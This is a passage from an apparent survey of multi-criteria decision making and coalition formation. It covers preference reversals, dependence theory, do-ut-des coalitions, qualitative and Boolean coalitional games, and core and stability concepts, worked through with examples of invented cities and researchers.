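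Many psychologists infer that people construct their tradeoffs while they choose, and that the menu affects those tradeoffs. On this view, a resident has no settled rate at which she would trade air for power, and seeing that the mixed plan beats another option gives her a reason to pick it. Another possible explanation is that people treat the menu as information about the options, as in the example of the diner and the frog's legs. An experimenter can make this less likely by stating every score, as the city does here.

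Changing the question can have a similar effect. In experiments that Payne reviews, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of gambles in which one had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. People tended to choose the gamble with the better chance but would often pay more for the one with the bigger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals in a Las Vegas casino, and economists who had set out to discredit the result reproduced it. Larger rewards did not make the reversals less frequent, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain them.

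One explanation is that people choosing between gambles compare them one attribute at a time, with the chance of winning mattering most, while people pricing a gamble start from the prize and adjust too little for the chance of winning it. If so, the weight on each attribute depends on whether people are asked to choose or to name a price. A utility function with the same random error in both tasks would not produce preference reversals that mostly run in one direction.

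### How hard it is to compare across attributes

The evidence so far favours several criteria over one noisy utility function only if the noise is the same for every comparison. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, model people whose comparisons become less precise as the tradeoff between two options becomes more pronounced. The model covers options with several attributes, gambles, and payments at different dates.

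A simple measure makes the idea concrete. Suppose the mayor values air and supply equally and adds the scores. For each pair of plans, divide the difference between the totals by the sum of the differences on the separate criteria. The result is 1 when one plan dominates the other and 0 when their advantages cancel exactly. (This ratio is an illustration and not a full statement of Shubatt and Yang's model.)

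| Pair | Difference in total | Differences on air and supply, added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed and small mixed | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Wind and small mixed | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Wind and mixed | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Wind and coal | 0 | 14 | 0.00 |

Wind beats the small mixed plan by 3 points in total, while the mixed plan beats the small mixed plan by only 2. Yet the second comparison is easier because it requires no trade-off between the criteria. If mistakes depended only on the difference in value, people would make more of them in this easier comparison.

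This can produce an attraction effect in someone who has a single, stable utility function. She isn't sure whether wind or the mixed plan is worth more. When the small mixed plan appears, she sees at once that the original mixed plan is better than the small one, but she can only guess that wind is better too. If she treats a clear win as evidence that a plan is good, she will lean towards the original mixed plan. Preference reversals can arise similarly, because pricing a gamble means comparing it with sure sums of money, which involves different tradeoffs from comparing it with another gamble.

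Shubatt and Yang show that their model can account for context effects, preference reversals, and behaviour that looks like distorted probabilities or excessive impatience. In their choice experiments, it explained a large share of the variation in how inconsistent people were from one problem to the next. When they changed the tradeoffs, some classic regularities reversed, as the model predicts. The reversals are stronger evidence, because a fixed bias in people's preferences should not change direction when only the difficulty of the comparison changes.

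The theory of incomplete preferences makes some of the same predictions. A resident with a preferential gap between wind and the mixed plan still can't decide after the city improves wind by a tenth of a point on supply. The same can happen to someone who has one utility function but finds tradeoffs hard and dominance easy to spot. Repeating the choice many times could help distinguish the two explanations. If the resident has one utility function and compares options imprecisely, the extra tenth should make her choose wind slightly more often, while a preferential gap gives no reason to expect any change. Detecting such a small shift would take thousands of choices from one person whose tastes stayed the same throughout.

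## Formal models of coalitions whose members have several goals

The people in those experiments could carry out their decisions without help, but many agents need something done that only someone else can do. Such an agent has to choose partners as well as options, and whether the partners agree depends on what they want from the agent.

### Dependence theory

Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues in Rome developed dependence theory around 1990. In this theory, an agent depends on another for a goal if it can't achieve the goal alone and the other can help. Rosaria Conte and Jaime Sichman later drew these relations as graphs that show who needs whose help, and for which goal.

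Two agents are mutually dependent if they need each other for the same goal, like two cities that must both pay for a bridge between them. They are reciprocally dependent if they need each other for different goals, as when one city has spare power and wants water while its neighbour has spare water and wants power. Mutual dependence leads to joint work, and reciprocal dependence leads to exchange. Exchange is riskier because a city that has already received its water saves money by never sending the power, whereas a city that stops paying for the bridge loses it.

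An agent may also depend on several others at once. If help from any one of them is enough, the agent can choose among them, which strengthens its position. If it needs all of them, each one can block the result.

In the basic analysis, an agent looks for help with one goal at a time, so a potential partner is either useful for that goal or not. This leaves out the common case where one partner could help with water, another with clean air, and a third with both but at a higher price.

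### Power structures and proposals

Sauro, Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre extended the theory to agents with several goals. They start from a power structure, which lists the agents, each agent's goals, and the sets of goals that each group of agents can bring about. The structure contains no prices or utilities.

Take four imaginary cities with one goal each.

| City | What it can offer | Its goal |
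|---|---|---|
| Damside | Hydroelectric power to Wellbrook or Tipfield, or both | Drinking water |
| Wellbrook | Drinking water to Damside | Enough power |
| Coalport | Power from coal to Tipfield | Somewhere to put its waste |
| Tipfield | Landfill space to Coalport | Enough power |

A proposal is a set of commitments, each specifying who will do what. For example, one proposal has four commitments: Damside sends power to Wellbrook, Wellbrook sends water to Damside, Coalport sends power to Tipfield, and Tipfield takes Coalport's waste. A coalition is the group of agents that would carry out a proposal.

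Agents compare proposals by the sets of their own goals that each one achieves, and they compare these sets only by inclusion. An agent prefers a proposal that achieves water and clean air to one that achieves only water, but it does not rank a proposal that achieves only water against one that achieves only clean air. This is Pareto dominance applied after the agent has reduced each scale to pass or fail, so the agent needs satisfaction conditions but no weights. Agents can compare burdens in the same way, preferring to drop a commitment if they still achieve every goal they achieved before.

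### Giving only to receive

"Do ut des" is Latin for "I give so that you give". A proposal has the do-ut-des property if every agent that gives something also gets something. To write this in symbols, let $R_i(p)$ be the set of agent $i$'s goals that other agents' commitments achieve under proposal $p$. The property then requires

$$R_i(p) \neq \varnothing \quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ that has a commitment in } p.$$

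The proposal with four commitments passes because each city gives one thing and receives the one thing it wants. If Tipfield withdrew its landfill, the proposal would fail, because Coalport would give power and get nothing.

The property allows a chain of favours in which no agent repays the one that helped it. For example, if Damside powers Tipfield, Tipfield takes Coalport's waste, and Coalport does something for Damside, each agent both gives and receives help. The property also allows an agent to receive help without giving any.

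*Strengthening Admissible Coalitions* (Boella, Sauro and van der Torre, 2006) adds a condition to the do-ut-des property because agents prefer coalitions whose components could not form independently. This condition, the composition property, rejects a proposal if one can split its commitments into two parts that each have the do-ut-des property. The combined requirement is called the indecomposable do-ut-des property.

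The four cities fail this test. Damside and Wellbrook can trade power for water, and Coalport and Tipfield can independently trade power for landfill space. A single agreement among all four would achieve nothing more than these two agreements, and it could do harm. If Tipfield closed its landfill and the single agreement collapsed, Damside might lose its water, even though its trade with Wellbrook doesn't depend on the landfill.

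### A second goal that links the pairs

Suppose Damside also wants clean air. Both Wellbrook and Coalport burn coal upwind of it, and its air meets the legal limit only if both stop. Damside therefore needs both of them for this goal. It has enough hydroelectric power to supply Tipfield in Coalport's place, which leads to a new proposal:

- Damside sends power to Wellbrook and to Tipfield.
- Wellbrook sends water to Damside.
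- Tipfield takes Coalport's waste.
- Wellbrook and Coalport jointly commit to stop burning coal.

Every city still gives something and receives something, but the agreement can no longer be split. Whichever part contains the joint commitment must also include the power Wellbrook receives and the landfill space Coalport receives, or those two cities would get nothing in return. Tipfield provides the landfill space, so the same part must include the power that Damside sends to Tipfield. That leaves only Wellbrook's water for the other part, and Wellbrook would not send water under an agreement that gave it nothing, so the four cities now pass both tests.

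The second goal matters only because the two goals require different partners. If Damside had wanted a bus service that Coalport could provide by itself, the agreement between Coalport and Tipfield could include it. Coalport would still both contribute to that agreement and benefit from it, so the two pairs could still form separately.

Damside prefers the new proposal to the two separate trades if it looks only at its goals, since it gets water and clean air instead of water alone. But it also has to supply a second city, so it can't rank the two arrangements if it compares commitments as well. Coalport can't rank them either, because it exchanges one commitment for another. Wellbrook has to give up coal and achieves no new goal, so it prefers the separate trades.

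Inclusion thus leaves the final choice open, but it removes many proposals before anyone discusses a price. The cities can make six commitments: five deliveries or services, and the joint promise about coal. Coalport can't both give up coal and sell power from it, which leaves 47 proposals. Only eight of these have the do-ut-des property, and six of those eight also have the composition property.

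Not all six are sensible. In one, Damside and Wellbrook trade power for water, and Damside also sends free power to Tipfield. This arrangement passes because Damside both gives and gets, and the gift can't stand alone as a separate agreement. The do-ut-des property does not require an agent to get something for each thing it gives.

### What changes with costs and benefits

A stricter, quantitative version of the property requires each agent to value what it receives more than what it gives. Suppose the four cities can assign numbers to both.

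| City | Value of its goals | Cost of its commitments | Net, two separate trades | Net, joint proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damside | Water 4, clean air 5 | Power to Wellbrook 2, power to Tipfield 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Wellbrook | Power 6 | Water 2, giving up coal 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Coalport | Landfill space 5 | Power to Tipfield 3, giving up coal 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tipfield | Power 5 | Landfill space 2 | 3 | 3 |

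Both arrangements meet the quantitative requirement. Another standard test is whether an arrangement is in the core, the set of outcomes that no group of agents could improve on for all its members by acting alone. Here, a group acts alone by signing a different proposal while the cities outside the group do nothing for it.

The joint proposal is in the core. To get more than 5, Damside would need both water and clean air while supplying at most one city. But Wellbrook would then have to provide water and give up coal, which leaves it with 3, no better than before. Without Damside, Wellbrook can't get power, and Coalport and Tipfield can only return to their old trade, in which Coalport gets 2 instead of 4.

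If Damside did not care about clean air, the joint proposal would bring it 4 in water at a cost of 4, a net of 0. Damside and Wellbrook would then leave to trade by themselves, which would give them 2 and 4 respectively. Damside's second goal therefore keeps the four-city coalition together.

However, the two separate trades are also in the core. Clean air is impossible without Wellbrook, and moving to the joint proposal would leave Wellbrook worse off by 1. Damside would gain 3 from the move, so it could compensate Wellbrook if the cities can pay each other. Without payments, Wellbrook can block clean air even though it has no stake in that goal.

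A proposal fails the do-ut-des property if some agent has to give and gets nothing it wants. That agent does better by withdrawing, so the proposal can't be in the core. Anyone looking for core outcomes can therefore discard all such proposals before calculating any utilities. Boella, Hulstijn and van der Torre (2005) proved a result of this type in *Admissible Agreements among Goal-directed Agents*: under some assumptions about the agents' preferences, a qualitative criterion of admissible coalitions can narrow a game-theoretic search.

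The argument about withdrawal requires a rule for weighing costs and benefits under which every commitment costs its giver something and an agent that gains no goal gets no other reward for helping. The rule can otherwise take almost any form. Damside could add up its gains as in the table, multiply them, or put water before everything else. The filter is unsafe if an agent enjoys helping or hopes to build a reputation, since it may then rationally help without gaining any goal on its list. Adding "a reputation for helping" to the list can repair this, but only if the other agents know about it.

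The composition property needs a further assumption about how a coalition's size affects its members. The two separate trades are in the core, and they stay there if the four cities write them into a single contract, because no pair would gain by leaving. If each extra partner means slightly more meetings and delays for every member, both pairs gain by leaving, and the core excludes the larger contract, as the composition property does. If a larger coalition saves money instead, perhaps because four cities can share one team of lawyers, the composition property rules out a coalition that all its members prefer.

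### Qualitative coalitional games

In 2004, Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne published a different model of coalitions with goals, the qualitative coalitional game. Each agent $i$ has a set of goals $G_i$ and is satisfied if the coalition achieves at least one of them, no matter which or how many. A function $V$ gives each coalition $K$ a collection $V(K)$ of choices, each a set of goals that the coalition can achieve together. Coalition $K$ is successful if some choice in $V(K)$ contains at least one goal of every member.

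With one goal per city, this model gives the same result as the composition property for the two pairs. In Wooldridge and Dunne's version of the core, a coalition is stable if it is successful and minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it is successful. Damside and Wellbrook are successful by themselves, so the coalition of all four is not minimal and therefore not stable.

The models give different results when Damside adds clean air to its goals. In a qualitative coalitional game, Damside is still satisfied with water alone, so it has no reason to bring in Coalport. Adding goals makes an agent easier to satisfy in such a game, but in the model with inclusion it gives the agent more to gain from a larger coalition.

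If Damside instead had the single goal "water and clean air", which only the joint proposal achieves, Damside and Wellbrook would no longer be successful as a pair. But Coalport and Tipfield would be, so the coalition of four would still not be minimal. A coalition is not minimal if any part of it could succeed alone, whereas the composition property rules it out only if its commitments split into parts that could each succeed alone.

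Wooldridge and Dunne analysed fourteen questions about these games. Deciding whether a coalition is successful is NP-complete. It is hard because some goals exclude others. Suppose a coalition of residents can achieve any set of goals that contains no incompatible pair, such as building on a site and keeping it as a park. Each resident has a list of acceptable goals, and the coalition is successful if it can achieve a compatible set with at least one goal from each list. This is the satisfiability problem of logic, the first problem proved NP-complete. Each resident corresponds to a clause, and each incompatible pair corresponds to a variable that is either true or false.

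If someone finds such a set, the residents can check it quickly. Checking that no smaller group could succeed is co-NP-complete. A single successful subgroup proves that the coalition is not minimal, but nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof when the coalition is minimal. Deciding whether a coalition is stable combines both problems. An agent may therefore find willing partners and still not know whether some of them could succeed without it.

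### Cooperative Boolean games

Qualitative coalitional games have no costs, so an agent that can reach its goal in two ways has no reason to prefer the one that takes less work. *Cooperative Boolean Games* (Dunne, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2008) added costs and allowed more complicated goals. In this model, each action is a variable controlled by exactly one agent. The variable is true if the agent performs the action and false otherwise. Performing an action costs the agent a fixed amount, and not performing it is free.

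An agent's goal is a formula built from these variables with "and", "or" and "not". A city's goal could be "the bridge opens and the neighbouring city does not build an airport". A city that controls only the bridge can't guarantee this goal, because the neighbour decides whether to build the airport.

If $\mu$ is the total cost of all actions in the game and $c_i(\xi)$ is what agent $i$ pays in outcome $\xi$, the agent's utility is

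$$u_i(\xi) = \begin{cases} 1 + \mu - c_i(\xi) & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } i\text{'s goal} \\ -c_i(\xi) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No agent's cost can exceed $\mu$, so an outcome's utility is at least 1 if it satisfies the agent's goal and at most 0 otherwise. The agent therefore ranks outcomes lexicographically, first by whether they satisfy its goal and then by its own cost.

Like the mayor's formula that multiplied air by 11, this formula matches the lexicographic rule only when outcomes are certain. If $\mu$ is 6, an agent that maximises expected utility will accept a cost of 1 to raise its chance of success only if the chance rises by more than 1/7.

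In the main example, two people can each go to a Bach concert or a Stravinsky concert. Person 1 lives nearer to the Stravinsky concert, so going there has a cost of 1 and going to Bach has a cost of 2. For person 2 the costs are reversed. The two may have different goals: a friend wants to be where the other is, a foe wants to go out without meeting the other, a solitary type only wants to go out, and an indifferent type has a goal that is true whatever happens.

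| Person 1 | Person 2 | Outcomes in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | Both at Bach, or both at Stravinsky |
| Foe | Foe | Person 1 at Stravinsky, person 2 at Bach |
| Friend | Solitary | Both at Bach |
| Indifferent | Friend | Both at home |
| Friend | Foe | None |

When a friend meets a solitary person, the solitary person goes to the nearer concert and the friend follows, paying 2 instead of 1. The indifferent person already has everything he wants and won't spend anything to help a friend. A friend and a foe never settle on a choice. If both are at home, the foe prefers to go to Stravinsky alone, and the friend then follows. The foe goes home to save the fare, the friend does the same, and both are back where they started.

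Dunne and colleagues prove that in every core outcome, each agent that pays anything has its goal met. This is close to the do-ut-des property, but here it follows from the definition of the core, because an agent that pays without reaching its goal can always stop paying.

The core in these games is defined so that a group can object to an outcome by changing its own actions while everyone else's stay the same, which has a surprising consequence for trade. Suppose Damside can send power and Wellbrook can send water, each at a cost of 1, so the total cost $\mu$ is 2. Each wants only what the other sends.

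| | Wellbrook sends water | Wellbrook sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Damside sends power | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Damside sends nothing | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is Damside's utility. If both cities send, Damside gains by stopping, because Wellbrook keeps sending water. If neither sends, both gain by starting together. If only one sends, that city gains by stopping. Some coalition can object to every outcome, so the core is empty, even though both cities prefer trading to not trading.

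Two friends don't have this problem, because each would lose the other's company by staying at home. Dependence theory draws the same distinction between agents that need each other for a shared goal and agents that exchange help with separate goals. Sauro, Boella and van der Torre avoid the empty core by making commitments part of a proposal, so a city that leaves an agreement also loses what the others promised in it. Their model suits partners who can enforce a contract or who deliver at the same time. Cooperative Boolean games describe what can happen when one partner's delivery isn't conditional on another's.

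### How hard it is to choose partners in these games

Dunne and colleagues show that deciding whether an outcome is in the core is co-NP-complete, even when there is only one agent and the outcome is that it does nothing. Suppose an agent controls all the variables of a formula plus one extra action, and its goal is to make the formula true and perform the extra action. If some assignment makes the formula true, the agent should act, so doing nothing is not in the core. If none does, no action can achieve the goal, and doing nothing is in the core. Checking whether doing nothing is in the core is therefore as hard as showing that a formula can never be true.

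The difficulty here comes from not knowing whether a complicated goal is achievable, not from bargaining, since the agent has nobody to bargain with. The problem is much easier for an agent with a goal like "water and power".

Deciding whether the core contains any outcome at all is harder still. The problem is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains questions of the form "is there an outcome such that no objection works?". Even if someone guesses the right outcome, verifying it means ruling out every objection, which is already a hard problem. Checking whether some fact is true in every core outcome, for example whether a given agent will have to pay, is at the same level of difficulty.

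If every goal uses only "and" and "or", an extra action never spoils anyone's goal, and one can quickly check whether it is stable for everyone to do everything. One drops each costly action in turn and sees whether its owner's goal still holds. If it does, the owner will stop doing that action, so the outcome is not in the core. This shortcut does not work for general formulas that contain "not", because dropping two actions together may help when dropping either one alone does not.

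These results all concern the worst case as games grow. Twenty possible actions give about a million outcomes, few enough for a computer to check one agreement against all the others in a moment, but a hundred actions give too many. In practice, an agent that needs partners may do well to look for agreements with few conditions, just as an agent choosing alone may do well to set modest thresholds.

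### When inclusion leaves too many coalitions unranked

The three models use Damside's wishes for water and clean air in different ways.

| What Damside gets | Compared by inclusion | Qualitative coalitional game | Boolean game, goal "water and clean air" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Worst | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Water only | Better than neither, unranked against clean air only | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
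| Clean air only | Better than neither, unranked against water only | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Both | Best | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Only comparison by inclusion expresses that one goal is better than none and two are better than one. A Boolean game with the goal "water or clean air" would give the same verdicts as the qualitative coalitional game, and no other formula helps, since a formula has only two values. (Dunne's agents can still use cost to separate outcomes in the same class.)

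This extra information comes with incomplete preferences, and the share of unranked pairs grows quickly with the number of goals. With $n$ goals there are $2^n$ possible sets of achieved goals, and inclusion ranks $3^n - 2^n$ of the pairs of these sets. Two goals leave one pair in six unranked, five goals leave 285 out of 496 (57 per cent), and ten goals leave 89 per cent. If the agent also compares its possible commitments by inclusion, each commitment has the same effect as another goal.

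Some of these gaps seem absurd. An agent that compares coalitions only by inclusion has no preference between one that achieves nine of the agent's ten goals and one that achieves only the tenth, though almost any real city would choose the first. Sauro's model therefore can't predict which partner an agent will choose when several partners offer different things, which is usually the case when an agent has a choice.

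Sauro and his colleagues reply that agents can see each other's goals more easily than each other's trade-offs. Wellbrook can learn from Damside's newspapers that Damside lacks clean water and clean air, but not how much water Damside would give up for cleaner air, and Damside may not want to say. Boella, Hulstijn and van der Torre designed their criterion so that a coalition can check whether it is admissible using only the information it already has, without asking outsiders or knowing what they would accept.

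In the example of the four cities, showing that the two trades could stand alone required knowing only who wants what and who can provide it, whereas checking whether the joint proposal was in the core required five values and seven costs. Each city would also have a reason to misstate its own numbers. Wellbrook, for instance, could exaggerate its cost of giving up coal so that Damside would offer it more.

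Inclusion is a good filter because a proposal that fails the do-ut-des property fails however the goals are weighted, as long as agents prefer to make fewer commitments, so no one has to learn the weights. The preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found strengthen this case, because a partner who asked about trade-offs might get one answer by asking for a choice and another by asking for a price.

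The defence is weaker if inclusion is supposed to describe an agent's own preferences. Damside may not know Wellbrook's trade-offs, but it can use its own, however rough. It would do better to filter proposals by what the others are likely to accept and then rank the remaining ones by everything it cares about. Goals may also be less visible than the defence assumes, because a goal includes a satisfaction condition. Wellbrook may know that Damside wants cleaner air but not whether the legal limit would satisfy Damside. If Damside's condition is less strict than Wellbrook thinks, it may be enough for Coalport alone to stop burning coal, and Wellbrook would lose its power to block the agreement.

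## Formal models of coalitions compared on several measures

Damside could rank its partners more finely if it knew how much water and clean air each coalition would bring, not only which goals the coalition would meet. Several models therefore score each coalition on every criterion. These models must also define what counts as an improvement, because a group that breaks away may do better on one criterion and worse on another.

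### Shapley's two kinds of equilibrium

Lloyd Shapley addressed this problem in 1959 for games between two opponents whose payoffs are lists of scores. When payoffs are single numbers, a game is in Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Shapley replaced this condition with two others. In a weak equilibrium, no player can raise its expected score on every criterion at once by such a change. In a strong equilibrium, no player can reach expected scores that dominate its current ones. For example, if a player gets (5, 4) and could switch to get (5, 5), the equilibrium may be weak but can't be strong.

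He proved that a pair of strategies is a strong equilibrium exactly when each player's strategy maximises some weighted sum of its expected scores, with all weights above zero. For a weak equilibrium, some weights may be zero. Weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal strategy here because the players can randomise, which makes the set of achievable expected scores convex. An equilibrium always exists, since any choice of weights turns the game into an ordinary one. But different weights usually give different equilibria, so an observer who doesn't know the players' weights can't predict much.

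### Several versions of the core

In 2002, Fernández, Hinojosa and Puerto worked out how the core changes when a coalition's value is a vector. Each coalition $S$ can secure a list of totals $v(S)$, one for each criterion, and its members divide each total among themselves. This suits water and power, which towns can transfer to each other, better than clean air. Let $X(S)$ be what the members of $S$ receive together when all the agents cooperate. With one criterion, a division is in the core if $X(S) \geq v(S)$ for every coalition. With several criteria, this inequality can hold for some and fail for others.

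Suppose three towns, Ash, Birch and Cedar, can build a joint plant that produces 12 units of power and 12 of water a day. Any two could instead build a smaller plant that produces 9 units of power and 3 of water. One town alone can build nothing. Whether Ash and Birch have an objection to a division of the joint plant's output depends on what counts as a gain from leaving.

| Cedar's share (power, water) | Ash and Birch together | More on at least one criterion by leaving? | Better by dominance? | More on both criteria? |
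|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (8, 8) | Yes | No | No |
| (4, 9) | (8, 3) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (4, 10) | (8, 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fernández and his colleagues developed two versions of the core. The preference core contains only divisions that give every group at least $v(S)$ on every criterion. The dominance core contains the divisions in which no group's $v(S)$ dominates what the group receives. If groups object only when they can gain on every criterion, as in Shapley's weak equilibrium, even more divisions count as stable.

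No division among the three towns is in the preference core. Each town belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' shares of power always add up to 24, but they would need to add up to 27 for every pair to have at least 9. The plentiful water can't make up for this, because the preference core treats each criterion as a separate game. Equal shares of (4, 4), however, are in the dominance core. Each pair then has 8 units of power and 8 of water, and would have to give up 5 units of water to gain one of power.

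The definitions differ in what they assume about trade-offs. A division in the preference core is stable whatever weights the groups put on power and water. A division is in the dominance core if, for each group, there is at least one set of positive weights under which the group would be content to stay. Suppose all three towns put weight $w$ on power and $1 - w$ on water. A pair's own plant is then worth $3 + 6w$, and its equal share of the joint plant is worth 8, so the pair will want to leave only if $w$ is above 5/6. If the towns are known to need water about as much as power, equal shares are therefore stable, even though they are outside the preference core.

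All these definitions compare group totals, which can hide what the members want. Suppose Ash cares only about power and has (1, 6), Birch cares only about water and has (7, 2), and Cedar has (4, 4). Ash and Birch together have (8, 8), and their own plant at (9, 3) doesn't dominate that. Yet both would gain by leaving if Ash took all 9 units of power and Birch all 3 units of water. (Birch would do better still if they stayed and it traded its power for Ash's water, which would give it 8 units of water.) To predict who will leave, we need each town's own trade-off between power and water as well as the group's total.

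### Public scores and private trade-offs

Ayumi Igarashi and Diederik Roijers gave each agent its own trade-off among the criteria in *Multi-criteria Coalition Formation Games*, a chapter of Rothe's *Algorithmic Decision Theory* (2017). Every possible coalition $S$ has a public list of scores $q(S)$. All members of a coalition get the same list, so they have nothing to divide. Each agent $i$ has a private utility function, which they assume is a weighted sum of the scores with weights $w_i$.

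The motivating example is a manager who assigns staff to teams. The manager may be able to predict how a new team would do from past figures on each team's productivity and conflicts, and from team leaders' reports on creativity. But the manager doesn't know how much each employee cares about productivity compared with creativity. Employees may be unable to put this into numbers, or may find it awkward to rank their colleagues openly.

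The aim is a partition, which puts every agent into exactly one coalition, that will not fall apart. Igarashi and Roijers use three standards of stability:

- A partition is core stable if no group could form a new coalition that all its members strictly prefer.
- It is Nash stable if no agent would rather join another existing coalition or be alone.
- It is individually stable if no agent has such a move that the coalition it wants to join would accept. A coalition accepts a newcomer if none of its members would be worse off.

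Every Nash-stable partition is also individually stable, because under Nash stability, a coalition can't turn anyone away. Individual stability fits research teams and firms, where newcomers need permission to join.

### Why a stable partition may not exist

Igarashi and Roijers give an example with three researchers.

| Team | Productivity | Creativity | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any researcher alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
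| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Researcher 1 cares only about productivity, researcher 2 only about creativity and researcher 3 only about timeliness. Suppose 1 and 2 form a team. Researcher 2 would rather work with 3, who is alone and accepts. Researcher 3 would then rather work with 1, who is now alone and accepts. Researcher 1 would rather work with 2, so the first team forms again. If all three work separately, any two will team up, and if they all work together, any one of them will leave. So no partition is individually stable or core stable.

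A much smaller disagreement between the researchers produces the same cycle. It occurs even if each of them puts a weight of 34 per cent on her favourite criterion and 33 per cent on each of the others. Each pair scores at least 1 on every criterion, with one extra point on a single criterion, so a researcher choosing between two partners only has to decide which extra point she values more. Igarashi and Roijers prove that two criteria are enough for this. For three or more agents, they construct games with no stable partition in which the agents' weights are arbitrarily close but not identical.

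If all the agents have the same weights, a partition that is both core stable and individually stable always exists. A simple procedure finds one. It picks the coalition with the highest weighted score (the largest one, if several tie and one contains another), sets its members aside, and repeats with the remaining agents. No member of the highest-scoring coalition can do better elsewhere, and no outsider can join without lowering the coalition's score. Agents will also reach an individually stable partition from any starting partition if they keep moving to coalitions that they prefer and that will accept them.

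Having several criteria can therefore make coalitions unstable only if the agents weigh them differently. Agents can also disagree about coalitions for other reasons. With one criterion for each agent, this model can represent any hedonic game, a game where agents care only about which coalition they are in. The model is more informative when there are many agents and few criteria, because a few weights then explain each agent's whole ranking.

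In a different kind of model, agents disagree about coalitions but can still form stable ones. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (De la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues, 2026) studies athletes who want to train with others of about the same pace. Fast and slow runners rank the groups differently, but a stable arrangement always exists, whether a runner minds the average difference in pace, the largest difference or the share of partners whose pace is too different. These runners differ only in pace. De la Haye and colleagues cite work by Milchtaich and Winter in which agents differ in several dimensions and dislike being far from their group's average, and there a stable arrangement may not exist.

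### Finding a partition by asking questions

A manager would have to ask far too many questions to learn every agent's full ranking. With ten agents, each belongs to 512 possible coalitions, and ranking that many can take nearly 3,900 comparisons per agent. Public scores reduce this number because the manager can use each answer to infer preferences between other pairs. Suppose there are two criteria, an agent puts weight $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second, and she prefers a coalition with scores (6, 2) to one with (3, 4). Then $w$ must be at least 0.4. The manager can infer that she also prefers (5, 1) to (2, 2), because that only requires $w$ to be above 0.25. If each question halves the range of possible weights, seven questions narrow it to less than 0.01, provided there are coalitions with suitable scores to ask about.

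Igarashi and Roijers's algorithm, local stability search, uses comparisons of this kind. It lets agents move to coalitions they prefer, in search of a partition where no agent prefers another coalition that would welcome it. For the three researchers, two or three questions are enough. The manager first asks researcher 1 which partner she prefers. If she names 2, the manager asks 2 the same question. If 2 names 1, they form a stable pair. If 2 names 3, the manager asks 3. If 3 names 2, those two form a stable pair, and if 3 names 1, the preferences form a cycle.

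How often a search like this fails depends on the scores and on how the agents' weights vary. If the researchers' weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that distribution favours no criterion, their scores make each researcher equally likely to prefer either partner. Two of the eight possible combinations of preferences form a cycle, so a stable partition exists with probability 3/4.

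Igarashi and Roijers tested their algorithm in simulations on randomly generated games and on games they call Author × Author, which represent scientists forming teams. It found individually stable partitions, and sometimes Nash-stable ones. They judged the number of questions small enough for people to answer. The simulations suggest that the games in the impossibility proof are not typical, at least of the kinds of games tested. The simulations don't show how the method would work with real employees, whose preferences may not fit a weighted sum. The algorithm also doesn't examine every partition, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no stable partition exists.

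### Judging each outcome or the average

The scores of a new team are a prediction, so an agent's choice of team can depend on whether it judges each possible outcome or the average. For example, the mayor's coin toss between wind and coal beat the mixed plan only when she applied her utility function to the average scores. A manager who publishes only average scores can't help agents that judge each outcome. For agents that use weighted sums, both methods give the same result, so the problem doesn't arise in Igarashi and Roijers's simulations.

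In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) explain that the right method depends on whether an agent cares about its average results or the result of each decision. They describe two commuters who can take a train, which costs 5 and has a travel time of 30, or a taxi, which costs 20 and has a travel time of 10. If both take the taxi, they split the fare. A commuter with a monthly budget cares about average cost, and may also need to be on time on at least 75 per cent of days. Another may have to be on time every day, so she has to judge each trip separately.

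This affects what the commuters can offer each other. Suppose both take the taxi every other day. Each has an average cost of 7.5 if they choose the same days and 12.5 if they choose opposite days. The average travel time is 20 either way, so commuters who care about averages have a good reason to coordinate. A commuter who needs the taxi every day can share it on any day, but she pays the full fare when her partner takes the train.

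The choice of method can determine whether an equilibrium exists. Suppose two cities, Hilltop and Lakeside, fund a regional agency. Every year, each city backs either clean air or power supply, and both cities get the same scores.

| | Lakeside backs air | Lakeside backs supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hilltop backs air | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Hilltop backs supply | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

Hilltop wants the region to excel at something, so its utility is the higher of the two scores. Lakeside wants neither criterion neglected, so its utility is the lower one. (The game is made up for illustration.)

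If the cities judge each year separately, Hilltop gets 4 and Lakeside gets 0 when they back the same thing, and each gets 2 when they don't. If each city tosses a coin every year to decide what to back, Hilltop gets 3 on average and Lakeside gets 1. Neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so the coin tosses are a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that such an equilibrium always exists when players have finitely many actions and every outcome gives each player a single number.

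Now suppose the cities care about average scores over many years. If Hilltop backs air with probability $p$ and Lakeside with probability $q$, the average scores are

$$\bigl(2(p+q),\; 4 - 2(p+q)\bigr).$$

Lakeside wants these scores to be equal, so it chooses $q = 1 - p$. Hilltop wants them as far apart as possible, so it always backs one option. If Hilltop always backs air, Lakeside always backs supply, and the scores average (2, 2). Hilltop can then raise its utility from 2 to 4 by switching to supply, which changes the average to (0, 4). Lakeside responds by switching to air, Hilltop switches back to air, and Lakeside switches back to supply. No values of $p$ and $q$ satisfy both cities, so no equilibrium exists.

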